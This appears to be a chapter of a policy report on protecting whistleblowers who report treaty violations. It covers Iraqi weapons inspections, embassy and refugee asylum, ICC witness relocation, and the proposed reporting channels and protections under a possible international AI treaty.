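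Because of the delay, inspectors ran out of time to conduct interviews abroad. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that he intended to request them "shortly". The UN withdrew its inspectors 11 days later, and the war began the next day. In June, he said in Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that interviews would have been the most promising way forward if inspections had continued. An inspectorate should agree on destinations, transport and legal status before the first inspection, because there may be no time to arrange them once someone has information to report.

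Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspectors in Iraq, claimed that the inspectors could quickly have accounted for Iraq's weapons programmes if they had been able to offer 100 people permanent residence in the United States in the 1990s. The CIA's 1949 law already lets that many people into the country each year.

It is hard to tell from the last round of inspections whether Duelfer was right that people needed more than a private conversation, because Iraq had little left to reveal. American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion, and many of the scientists who told UNMOVIC that nothing remained were presumably telling the truth. But at least one scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge programme, had buried documents and components for enriching uranium in his garden in Baghdad. He kept them there through the inspections of the 1990s and those of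 2002 and 2003, and handed them over only in June 2003, after Saddam Hussein had fallen. He then moved to the United States with his family. His case supports Duelfer's view, although Obeidi waited for the end of the regime and not just for the offer of a visa.

Reporters can still be in danger after they leave the country. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995 and gave inspectors extensive information. The regime lured him back the following year and killed him. Because lonely exiles are easier to lure home, resettlement should include some help with staying abroad, such as work and contact with relatives.

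Iraq was also an unusually favourable case, because the Security Council had ordered the government to cooperate and a large army was gathering at its borders. Portnoy doubted in 1971 that anyone could protect an informer's right to travel against a hostile government. Iraq's agreement to let scientists leave is the best evidence against him, but nobody found out whether Iraq would have kept its word. No other inspectorate can count on that kind of pressure.

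### Shelter in an embassy

If her government won't let her leave, the engineer could try a foreign embassy. The leading judgment on embassy asylum is the International Court of Justice's decision of November 1950 in a dispute between Colombia and Peru. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian opposition leader, entered the Colombian embassy in Lima in January 1949. Peru wanted to try him for his part in a failed military rebellion three months earlier. Colombia declared that his offence was political, granted him asylum, and asked Peru to let him leave safely.

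The Court held by 14 votes to two that Colombia could not bind Peru by deciding on its own that the offence was political, and by 15 to one that Peru did not have to let him leave. The judges stressed that asylum in an embassy differs from territorial asylum. A refugee abroad is already outside the territory of the state that wants him, but a person in an embassy is still inside it, so sheltering him limits that state's authority.

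In a second judgment, in June 1951, the Court held that the asylum should have ended but that Colombia did not have to hand Haya de la Torre over. Neither country was required to concede, and he stayed in the embassy until 1954.

Latin American states then reversed much of the first judgment by treaty. Under the Caracas Convention of 1954, the country that grants asylum decides whether the offence is political, and the other government must let the person leave. This is the clearest example of states accepting such a duty, but the convention applies only among some Latin American countries and does not cover people facing trial for ordinary crimes.

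That exception matters because the engineer's government would call her an ordinary criminal. In April 2024 Mexico granted asylum to Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador who was sheltering in its embassy in Quito. Ecuador had convicted him of corruption and argued that this disqualified him from asylum. Ecuadorian police broke into the embassy the night Mexico granted it and took him away, although both countries belong to the Caracas Convention.

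Outside Latin America, a reporter who took refuge in an embassy would be in the position of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents. He entered the Ecuadorian embassy in London in June 2012 to avoid extradition to Sweden, and he also feared that the United States would prosecute him. Ecuador granted him asylum that August, but Britain does not recognise diplomatic asylum and refused to let him travel to the airport. He lived in the embassy for almost seven years, until a new Ecuadorian president withdrew the asylum in April 2019 and British police carried him out.

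An embassy therefore works best for a short stay while diplomats negotiate. The engineer would also have to get her husband and children past the guards and keep them in a few rooms until the dispute ended.

Melman and Szilard hoped that the inspectorate's offices could also shelter reporters. Local police usually may not enter the premises of international organisations, but governments have guarded against their use as refuges. In its 1947 agreement with the United States, the UN promised to keep its New York headquarters from becoming a refuge for people avoiding arrest. A treaty guarantee for reporters would have to allow such refuge and include a promise of safe passage like the one in the Caracas Convention.

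### Would she count as a refugee?

The 1951 Refugee Convention cannot help the engineer until she has left her country, because its definition of a refugee, quoted in ORLIR (2017), covers only a person who is "outside the country of his nationality". The convention does not require her government to give her a passport, or another government to give her a visa. About 40 countries, including India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, had joined neither the convention nor its 1967 protocol when ORLIR counted them. If she reaches one of those countries, she has to rely on its laws and on other treaties.

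Where the convention does apply, the country the reporter has reached decides whether she qualifies, according to the UN refugee agency's handbook (UNHCR, 1992). She must show a well-founded fear of persecution for one of the reasons the convention lists. According to *Nexus to civil or political status*, a legal text on this requirement, her claim fails if the harm she faces is not linked to one of those reasons, however wrongful it is.

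A hostile government would say that it wants to prosecute the reporter rather than persecute her. The Federal Lawyer (2013), an American legal magazine, discusses this distinction in the case of Edward Snowden, who had just given journalists secret documents about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Countries normally treat enforcing a criminal law as a sovereign right. Geoff Gilbert, who edited a leading journal of refugee law, firmly believed that Snowden faced prosecution and so was not a refugee.

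Punishment under an ordinary law can still be persecution, for example if the law is unjust or if the government imposes a far harsher sentence because of a person's opinions. The engineer could point to a closed trial or a possible death sentence. She would then have to show that she faced this treatment because of her political opinion, even if she had never joined a party or attended a protest.

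American decisions on corruption can help a reporter seeking asylum. The National Whistleblower Center quotes a federal appeals court's ruling in the case of Dionesio Grava, a customs officer from the Philippines who had reported his superiors for smuggling. The court rejected an immigration board's finding that his whistleblowing did not express a political opinion because he had not supported any political theory. It held that where corruption is closely tied to how the government operates, retaliation against someone who exposes it may be persecution for a political opinion. In 2011 the American immigration appeals board also accepted that opposing state corruption can express a political opinion in some circumstances.

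A weapons programme that a ministry has ordered in breach of a treaty is even more closely tied to government than the smuggling racket in Grava's case, but Grava had not revealed state secrets. The judge in the engineer's case would have to weigh her government's national security claim, and many judges are reluctant to question such claims. Her own work in the hidden hall could also count against her, because the Refugee Convention excludes people if there is serious reason to think they have committed certain grave crimes. A country that refused her refugee status for that reason still could not lawfully send her back to torture, since the Convention against Torture allows no exceptions.

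A treaty could remove most of this uncertainty by requiring members to treat a protected report as the expression of a political opinion, and punishment for such a report as persecution. American law has already decided a similar question in advance. The Federal Lawyer notes that it makes fear of enforcement under China's one-child policy a ground for refugee status, although China regarded the policy as ordinary law. These treaty rules would be a much smaller change than a new right of asylum, and would help anyone who was already abroad, as Vladimir Pasechnik was.

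It would not help a person who was still looking for a country to take her in. Snowden asked about 20 governments for asylum in the summer of 2013, while he was stuck at a Moscow airport with a cancelled passport. Several replied that he had to be on their territory to apply. Russia, which he had meant only to pass through, let him stay. A person who reports her government and then depends on its main rival will find it much harder to convince anyone that she acted to uphold the treaty.

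The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, took up the problem two years later. A committee draft stated that whistleblowers from national security agencies "should be granted asylum in any member State" if they faced persecution at home and their disclosures met certain standards. *Resolution 2060 (2015)*, which the Assembly adopted on 23 June 2015, calls on governments to grant asylum "as far as possible under national law". Governments do not have to follow the Assembly's resolutions, but this one shows that an official European body was willing to recommend asylum for people who reveal state secrets, including those of the United States, an ally of its members.

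### The American bill for Iraqi scientists

The United States came close to passing a law written for insiders like the engineer. The Senate approved a first version in 2002, but the House of Representatives did not act on it. The Senate passed a second version without objection on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors left Iraq and after the war had begun. The text is in the Congressional Record, under *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003).

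The bill would have admitted up to 500 people who had worked on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, had critical and reliable information about them, and were in danger because they had provided it or would provide it. Relatives did not count towards the 500, and could include parents, married children and anyone else the attorney general approved. This generous definition covered family members whom a narrower law would leave behind as hostages.

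In other ways it was harsh. No court could review the attorney general's decisions. Scientists had to tell the American government everything they knew, but did not have to talk to the UN's inspectors. Until they received permanent residence, they had to report on their movements and give up most of their rights to contest deportation, except where they faced persecution or torture.

The bill would therefore have rewarded people for helping the US government rather than the inspectors. An Iraqi who trusted the UN but not the United States, which was preparing to invade Iraq, would not have qualified. Someone who accurately reported that a programme had ended could have qualified, but might well have feared that American officials, who were sure it still existed, would not consider his information "reliable".

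That danger was real, because another Iraqi was already living in Germany on the basis of a false story. Rafid al-Janabi, an engineer whom American officials code-named Curveball, sought asylum there in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and the American government used his account to argue for war. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. Blix, who received many tips that came from defectors, said afterwards that professionals treat such information with great caution. Inspectors found something at a site that an intelligence agency had suggested in only three cases, and none involved weapons of mass destruction.

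An asylum scheme should therefore offer the same protection to witnesses who say there is nothing to find as to those who reveal where something is hidden. An inspectorate could do this by offering refuge to anyone it had asked to testify who was in danger as a result, whatever they said. It would then have to choose its witnesses using staff lists and other evidence, because an open offer on those terms would attract many people who knew nothing relevant.

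The bill lost much of its purpose after the invasion and never became law. The last step listed on LegiList is its referral to a House subcommittee on 5 May 2003. If the House had passed the first version in 2002, the inspectors would have had something to offer from their first day in Iraq.

### How other institutions relocate witnesses

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, has more experience of moving witnesses than any arms inspectorate. Its staff first try less drastic measures, such as hiding a witness's identity or moving them within their own country. If those are not enough, the Court can send the witness and close relatives abroad, but only to a country that agrees to take them.

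More than 20 of the International Criminal Court's roughly 125 members have signed agreements to take in witnesses who need to relocate. The terms are mostly secret, because publishing them would help anyone looking for the witnesses. A state that signs can normally still refuse a particular person. Since 2010 a special fund has helped pay for relocation to countries that are willing but cannot afford it, which widens the choice beyond rich Western states. An arms inspectorate could copy this system almost unchanged, and would have good reason to include some neutral countries.

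Relocating witnesses did not prevent the collapse of the International Criminal Court's cases against Kenya's leaders over the violence that followed the December 2007 election. People can still pressure a relocated witness's relatives at home or offer the witness money by telephone. The prosecutor reported that 17 witnesses who had agreed to testify against William Ruto, then the deputy president, had withdrawn. The judges ended the trial in April 2016 for lack of evidence, and one of them blamed witness interference and political meddling. Kenya was a member of the Court at the time and had a legal duty to cooperate with it.

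The UN Convention against Corruption has far more parties, about 190, but its obligations are weaker. Each state must take appropriate measures, within its means, to protect witnesses who testify about corruption and, where appropriate, their relatives, which can include relocating them. States need only "consider" making agreements to relocate people to one another's territory. The same weak wording, "consider", applies to protecting people who report corruption in good faith but do not testify. The engineer's letter to the inspectorate would put her in this less protected group.

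Some governments also run their own schemes. America's Rewards for Justice programme pays foreigners for information on subjects including the financing of North Korea's weapons, and can relocate them. But the American government chooses whom to help, as it does with defectors.

### How much of Clark and Sohn's promise exists

States have gone further in accepting a ban on punishing reporters than in accepting any other protection. The torture protocol forbids direct and indirect penalties for giving information to an international inspectorate, and the Aarhus Convention has a similar rule and a person to enforce it, though only weakly. Clark and Sohn's clause is therefore no longer utopian, since states can adopt such a ban without a world government. But no state seems to have accepted one for reports about its weapons.

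Nothing in force matches the right of asylum in the model nuclear weapons convention, but weaker forms of protection exist. The International Criminal Court relocates witnesses and their close relatives, and the corruption convention encourages states to do the same, though each receiving country can refuse to take them. Rewards exist only because individual governments choose to pay them.

No treaty in force appears to put a duty on "any person" to report their own government to an international body. No global treaty seems to oblige a government to let someone leave when it says that she knows military secrets. The Caracas Convention comes closest to requiring this, but it applies in only one region and covers only people who have already reached an embassy. The 1996 European agreement protects travel to and from the human rights court, but lets governments restrict that travel for national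 security.

Clark and Sohn also did not require governments to let reporters leave the country. Until governments accept such a duty, an inspectorate can best protect reporters whose names it has kept secret and those who are already abroad.

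## How an international AI agency could receive tips and protect those who send them

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system may become. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, and their plans for checking compliance rely partly on people reporting violations. Most of these plans concern training, the long computation in which specialised chips turn data into an AI model. States would declare their large groups of chips and what they used them for, and an agency would look for undeclared groups. Private companies hold much of the knowledge the agency would need, which changes what a treaty guarantee has to do.

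### The employer comes before the police

An engineer at an AI company who reports a violation has to worry about her employer first, whereas the engineer at the enrichment plant fears her government. The company can dismiss her, sue her over trade secrets and make it hard for her to find work elsewhere without involving a prosecutor.

It may also control her savings. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter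 that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A treaty would partly resolve the second complaint, because a training run above an agreed limit would be a violation that someone could report.

It is hard to tell from outside why a company fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave a different reason, which she denies, and her former colleagues have no easy way to tell who is right. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats OpenAI's more recent firings as evidence that companies should not police themselves. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI employees, so he is an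 advocate as well as a witness.

Older cases from other industries give some idea of the danger. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. The sample leaves out people who reported quietly and were never identified, so it probably overstates the risk to someone who reports carefully.

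Many AI engineers are also foreigners whose right to stay depends on their job. In the United States, someone on the usual visa for skilled workers has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. An engineer's dismissal can therefore force the family to leave the country where they live, as well as depriving them of income.

If a government ran the project itself, or classified a company's work for the military, reporting a violation could again be treated as treason. A ban on unfair dismissal would do little for an engineer charged with espionage. An AI treaty would need to protect people from both employers and states, and the same person may need both protections, because a company can become part of a state programme while they work there.

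### Would AI employees report?

There is little evidence on how willing AI workers would be to send tips. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which 82 per cent of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputation. That is discouraging, but a meeting is close to the worst place to raise a concern, since everyone can see who raised it. Someone who stays silent there might still send an anonymous tip to an agency.

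AIWI's records fit this reading. It has documented six named insiders at AI companies and 16 anonymous ones, and it finds that anonymous reports through journalists now far outnumber public disclosures. AIWI and Coventry University are also surveying staff at six leading developers about what stops them from speaking up. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI campaigned among employees for internal reporting channels.

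There are fairly few potential reporters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the people whom developers publicly credited for three well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If one contributor in a thousand would report a violation within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 25 per cent for a team the size of GPT-4's and 71 per cent for one the size of Gemini's. The lists leave out most of the people who build data centres, supply the chips and pay the bills, who could also report a hidden site. But a government that wanted to cheat would use a smaller and more carefully chosen team.

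People stay silent because they doubt that anyone would act on a report, as well as because they fear punishment. This doubt discouraged at least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, all of whom eventually reported. The share is probably higher among people who never reported.

### What the AI proposals offer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, includes detailed protection for people who report violations. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. States would have to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. An international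 agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate compliance checks.

The draft permits people to report violations but does not require them to. The agency must run secure channels that people can use anonymously, and each state must set up a domestic channel that connects to them. States must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, lawsuits, prosecution, visa cancellation and restriction of movement. Confidentiality agreements are void where they would block a protected report. States must also offer asylum or humanitarian protection to people who report violations and to their families, give them travel documents and arrange safe transit. The draft treats close associates endangered by a report as if they had made it.

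The travel provisions partly fill a gap in Clark and Sohn's plan. A state that stopped someone from traveling as punishment for reporting a violation would breach the MIRI draft, though it could still claim that a general travel ban was the reason. The treaty's council could respond to a breach by demanding extra monitoring of that state's AI work.

Two other provisions would probably cause trouble. One protects people who give information to "the coalition or a Party", so a Chinese engineer who took evidence to the CIA, or an American who took it to the Chinese government, would formally have the same protection as someone who went to the agency. Neither government is likely to accept that, and limiting protection to reports made to the agency would do little harm to honest reporters.

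The more serious problem is that two paragraphs may conflict on secrecy. One allows the agency to disclose a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary. The other requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can make its own assessment. A report about an American company could therefore go straight to Washington, and one about a Chinese company to Beijing. The drafters wanted to reassure the two powers that the agency was hiding nothing from them, but they could do that and still exempt names, original messages and any detail that would identify the sender.

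Other proposals are less specific. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, suggests asylum guarantees and reporting channels that work under intense state surveillance, and rates such a programme as feasible within a year. That seems reasonable for the channels but optimistic for asylum, which depends on other countries' consent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, also treats whistleblowing as a way to verify an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods and ranks whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects.

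| Proposal | Channel | Protection from punishment | Rewards | Asylum | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Agency channel, linked to one in each state | Broad ban on retaliation | Left open | Yes, with family | The agency and member states |
| Baker and colleagues | Routine visits to a secure building | Anonymity | Suggested | Suggested | The verifying side runs the building and the inspected side sends its staff |
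| Scher | Secure and anonymous channels | Modelled on American financial law | Suggested | Suggested, with family | Not settled |
| Beri and Baker | A whistleblower office that accepts anonymous tips | Ban on retaliation, witness protection | A share of the fine | Special visas | Mainly a national government |

The rewards in these plans follow the programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The SEC pays tipsters 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects because of their tips, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. This model works when a company pays a fine for breaking the law, but there may be no fine to share when a government breaks a treaty, so an agency would need its own reward fund. The MIRI drafters left payment out of their text, noting that states might see it as paying citizens to defect.

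Baker and colleagues propose interviews similar to Lewis Bohn's routine ones, because an encrypted website is little help to someone whose computer the state has bugged or whose desk is under a camera. The inspected country would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the other side has secured, where each would talk to an inspector in private. Every visit would last the same time, so a long conversation would not give anybody away.

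Interviewing staff at the AI developers would take few inspectors. The MIRI draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing each of them for half an hour twice a year would take 5,000 hours, which about five inspectors could cover if each held interviews for five hours a day, 220 days a year. A chip manufacturer such as TSMC would be much harder to cover, because it has around 100,000 employees and would need about 90 inspectors at the same rate.

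The plan depends on interviews being private. The MIRI draft and Scher's later paper both allow a researcher's home country to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, which would allow government minders like those who sat beside Iraqi scientists in the 1990s. Baker and colleagues propose a better safeguard, in which both sides agree in advance on what inspectors may ask. Employees could then tell their own government if an inspector sought other information.

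Scher adds that at least five employees from different parts of a company could regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no banned research. An engineer who has to sign a false statement has a strong reason to report the research first. Scher also wants leaders to tell the public that secret AI projects are serious offences even when a superior orders them. Szilard wanted an American president to do much the same. The director of the CIA set a loose precedent in 1973 by ordering all its employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

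### The channels that exist in late 2026

The European Union already runs something close to an international tip line. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) explains that the tool is for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders. They can write anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. Officials can then ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the sender is, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. Other people can use a separate complaint form, described in CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

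The office began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives the same date for the start of legal protection under the EU's whistleblower directive. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the directive requires her employer to prove that the report was not the reason. It also shields her from trade-secret claims if she had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary. The directive offers no reward or asylum. The AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes, so a secret state project would fall outside the system.

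California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives weaker protection. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards. The law as passed covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to discover a hidden training run may not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a report of a danger, rather than of a breach of the law itself, is protected only if the danger threatens more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

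Congress has considered broader rules. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act has its own version. Coons argued in a statement from his office (2025) that technology companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators or the public do. The idea has support in both parties, and more than 30 senators belong to a whistleblower caucus, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

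Grassley's bill would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The defence amendment would add contractors. But the bills have several gaps:

- They let a reporter defeat a confidentiality agreement in court, but do not penalise a company for imposing one. The SEC does penalise this, and in one case the penalty was $18 million. Employees often obey agreements that no court would enforce.
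- They do not clearly forbid a company to take back a reporter's shares.
- They leave out unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can simply switch off.
- They do not protect a reporter's visa, which AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) calls a powerful deterrent.
- Grassley's bill pays no rewards, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes, although an AI employee who reports securities fraud may qualify for the SEC's.

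All three were still proposals in August 2026. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on another Senate draft, which would override state AI laws. If it displaced SB 53 before Congress passed something better, engineers in California could lose their current protection.

### When a report crosses a border

National laws usually specify who may receive a protected report. SB 53 names California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The main American trade-secret law gives immunity for confidential reports to American officials and lawyers. The EU directive covers reports to national and EU authorities. None of the three would cover a report from an engineer in San Francisco to an AI agency in Geneva.

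She might also break export law. American companies need a licence to share some technologies with foreigners, even inside the United States, because the law treats sharing them as an export. If her report explained how a controlled chip worked and a foreign inspector read it, she could have committed an offence separate from any breach of her contract.

The AI Office in Brussels would accept a tip about an American company that sells its models in Europe. But European countries put the directive into effect through their own employment laws, which would probably not help her if she lost her job in California.

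Under American financial regulation, a foreigner could be paid for a tip and still have no American remedy for losing his job over it. In 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to a whistleblower living abroad. The month before, an American appeals court had ruled against Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer who said that Siemens had dismissed him for objecting to corrupt payments in China and North Korea. The court held that the ban on retaliation in the law that provides for such awards did not apply to events outside the United States.

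Beri and Baker suggest using American S visas for people abroad who report violations. The government grants these visas to people with important information about criminal organisations or terrorism, and the law caps them at 250 a year. A company that trained a model in breach of a treaty might not fit either category, so Congress would probably have to add one.

A treaty could fix much of this with one rule requiring every member to treat a report to the agency like a report to its own authorities. Existing national protections would then also cover people who report to the agency. Those in countries with weak laws would still be badly exposed, so the treaty would also need its own minimum standards.

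### How the nuclear and chemical agencies treat individuals

The two obvious models for an AI agency both lack a worked-out system for tips from individuals. The IAEA studies scientific papers and other public sources, and its staff must keep confidential information secret. Baker and colleagues point out that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Private groups have sometimes alerted it too. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, and the agency's director visited Natanz in February 2003.

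The exiles could speak because they were already abroad, but the agency had nothing to offer anyone inside Iran who had helped them. The MIRI drafters conclude that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection agreements under it would protect an informant from her own government, though her country's domestic law might. They wrote their asylum clause partly for this reason.

The IAEA can act on information on its own initiative. In 1993 it demanded a special inspection in North Korea, partly because of intelligence that a member state had supplied. North Korea refused, and the agency reported the country to the Security Council.

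The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has less freedom to act on tips. Only a member state can request a challenge inspection, and Scher notes that no state ever has. A chemist who wrote to the OPCW about a hidden laboratory would therefore need a government to take up her case. The OPCW does use evidence from individuals when it investigates attacks. After the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, its team could not visit safely, so it interviewed witnesses who were already out of the accused government's reach in a neighbouring country, and did not publish their names.

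An AI treaty should copy the chemical treaty's rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft instead requires the council's consensus before inspectors can go anywhere, so a single council member friendly to the accused state could block them.

### One tip, from receipt to relocation

Suppose the MIRI draft's limits are in force. A network engineer is working in a member state on a visa that her employer sponsors. Her manager sends her to a rented warehouse to connect 1,000 H100 chips and tells her not to discuss the job. She can see from the traffic between the chips that they are training a model. Under the draft's assumptions, training on that many chips would pass the legal limit in about 12 days. Her knowledge matters because the drafters are unsure whether intelligence services could find a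 group of that size.

She uses her own phone, away from home and work, to open the agency's encrypted site. It gives her a random code and asks where the chips are, how many there are and when they started. It does not ask for her name, and it tells her not to upload company code or documents. The rule against uploads protects both the company's legitimate secrets and her, since copying files is the easiest thing for an employer to detect and a prosecutor to charge.

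Suppose a woman sends the agency a tip about a warehouse. An intake officer rewrites her message as a few plain facts and keeps the original on a computer with no outside connection. Nobody else at the agency sees her wording. The officer also asks her how many people know about the warehouse, because if only four do, any question from the agency will put her under suspicion.

This kind of tip is easier to sift than a nuclear one would be. The engineer cannot know whether the company has declared the warehouse, but the agency has a register of every large group of chips and can look up the address in minutes. If the address is missing, the agency checks whether anyone gave notice of a chip transfer to the area, which the draft requires 14 days in advance, and whether satellite images show new cooling equipment. It can also ask the engineer a question that only someone who had been inside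 could answer.

An international AI agency could afford enough staff to review its tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and Beri and Baker cite one estimate that it has only 30 to 50 people to sift them, which is at least 500 tips per person. If an AI agency received a tenth as many tips, ten officers would each review about one per working day.

The agency replies through her inbox within two days. It says that it has read her report and is checking it, and tells her what to avoid, such as searching her company's files for more proof. It can't tell her whether an inspection is coming, because a leak would warn the company. An adviser outside the investigation could explain her legal position. Beri and Baker recommend such a service because whistleblowers are often under great stress and unsure whether what they saw was a violation.

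An inspection prompted by a tip would reveal that somebody had talked. To hide which site the tip was about, the agency could visit the warehouse and four innocent sites in the same week. But the MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so at five inspections per tip, the agency could follow up only four tips a year there. It would do better to use routine visits as cover and not count them toward the limit.

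Speed matters as well. If sifting takes two days, the council takes three, and the state takes the full 24 hours allowed to open the site, inspectors arrive on the sixth day after her report. They could stop the run only if she reported it within about six days of its start. A later visit could still find the chips and prove the violation, but by then someone may have copied the finished model elsewhere.

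Whether to relocate the person who sent the tip should depend on the danger she faces, whether or not the tip proves correct. If the company acted alone, she may not need to leave the country. The most useful protection could be a residence permit that no longer depends on her employer, which her host country can grant on its own. If the host government ordered the training run, she and her family have to leave, ideally on an ordinary trip before inspectors arrive. The agency would then need relocation agreements with receiving states, similar to the agreements the International Criminal Court uses for witnesses.

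A small office could begin some of this work before any treaty existed, if a few governments or a foundation paid for it.

| Step | What an office could start alone | What needs a treaty or national law |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | An encrypted site and trained staff | A ban on blocking or monitoring it, and a right to use it |
| Identity protection | Storing no names, rewriting messages | An exemption from sharing with member states, penalties for leaks |
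| Sifting | Satellite images and public records | Access to the register of chips |
| Reply | A secure inbox and legal advice | Immunity for answering follow-up questions |
| Inspection | Asking for a voluntary visit | A right of entry |
| Relocation | Finding willing countries, paying for travel | A duty to admit reporters and to let them leave, secure residence permits |

Using such an office would be much riskier for the reporter than using one backed by a treaty, and the office should tell her so before she writes anything.

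### Objections from companies and governments

Companies will say that an open channel puts their trade secrets at risk. This concern is fairly easy to answer for hidden chips, because a report needs to give only a place and an activity. Baker and colleagues would also deny treaty protection to any transfer of models, data or code. Reports of banned research are more difficult, because the person may have to explain the illegal work, and an important idea for improving AI may fit into a few sentences. The explanation could give a rival a valuable secret and spread knowledge that the treaty was meant to contain. The agency would need a very small group of cleared specialists to handle such reports, and companies would still have reason to worry.

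The channel is also most needed for tips about research. Scher cites a finding that developers made about half of the technical advances behind two major models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small, so the people involved may be the only source of information.

Flooding an AI agency with false tips would also be easier than when Portnoy worried about it, because a government or company could use a language model to write thousands of detailed, plausible ones in a day. Checking tips against the register would rule out many of them, and follow-up questions about the inside of a building would rule out others. False private interviews are harder to produce in bulk, because each needs a real employee. This is another reason to prefer Baker and colleagues' routine visits where a government will allow them, and to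 keep the website for people who cannot attend an interview.

Even if the agency did not share raw reports with rival governments, the Cold War objection about espionage would remain strong for military projects, where even the location of a data centre may be a lawful secret.

Automation may weaken the scheme. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and a project that once needed 500 people might soon need 50. If one person in a hundred would report a violation within a year, the smaller staff would cut the chance of a report from about 99 to 39 per cent. Baker and colleagues reply that people would still have to lead the project, build and maintain the data centre, and perhaps oversee the AI systems. They also raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove that behaviour,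 but it would need people to do so, and one of them might report it.
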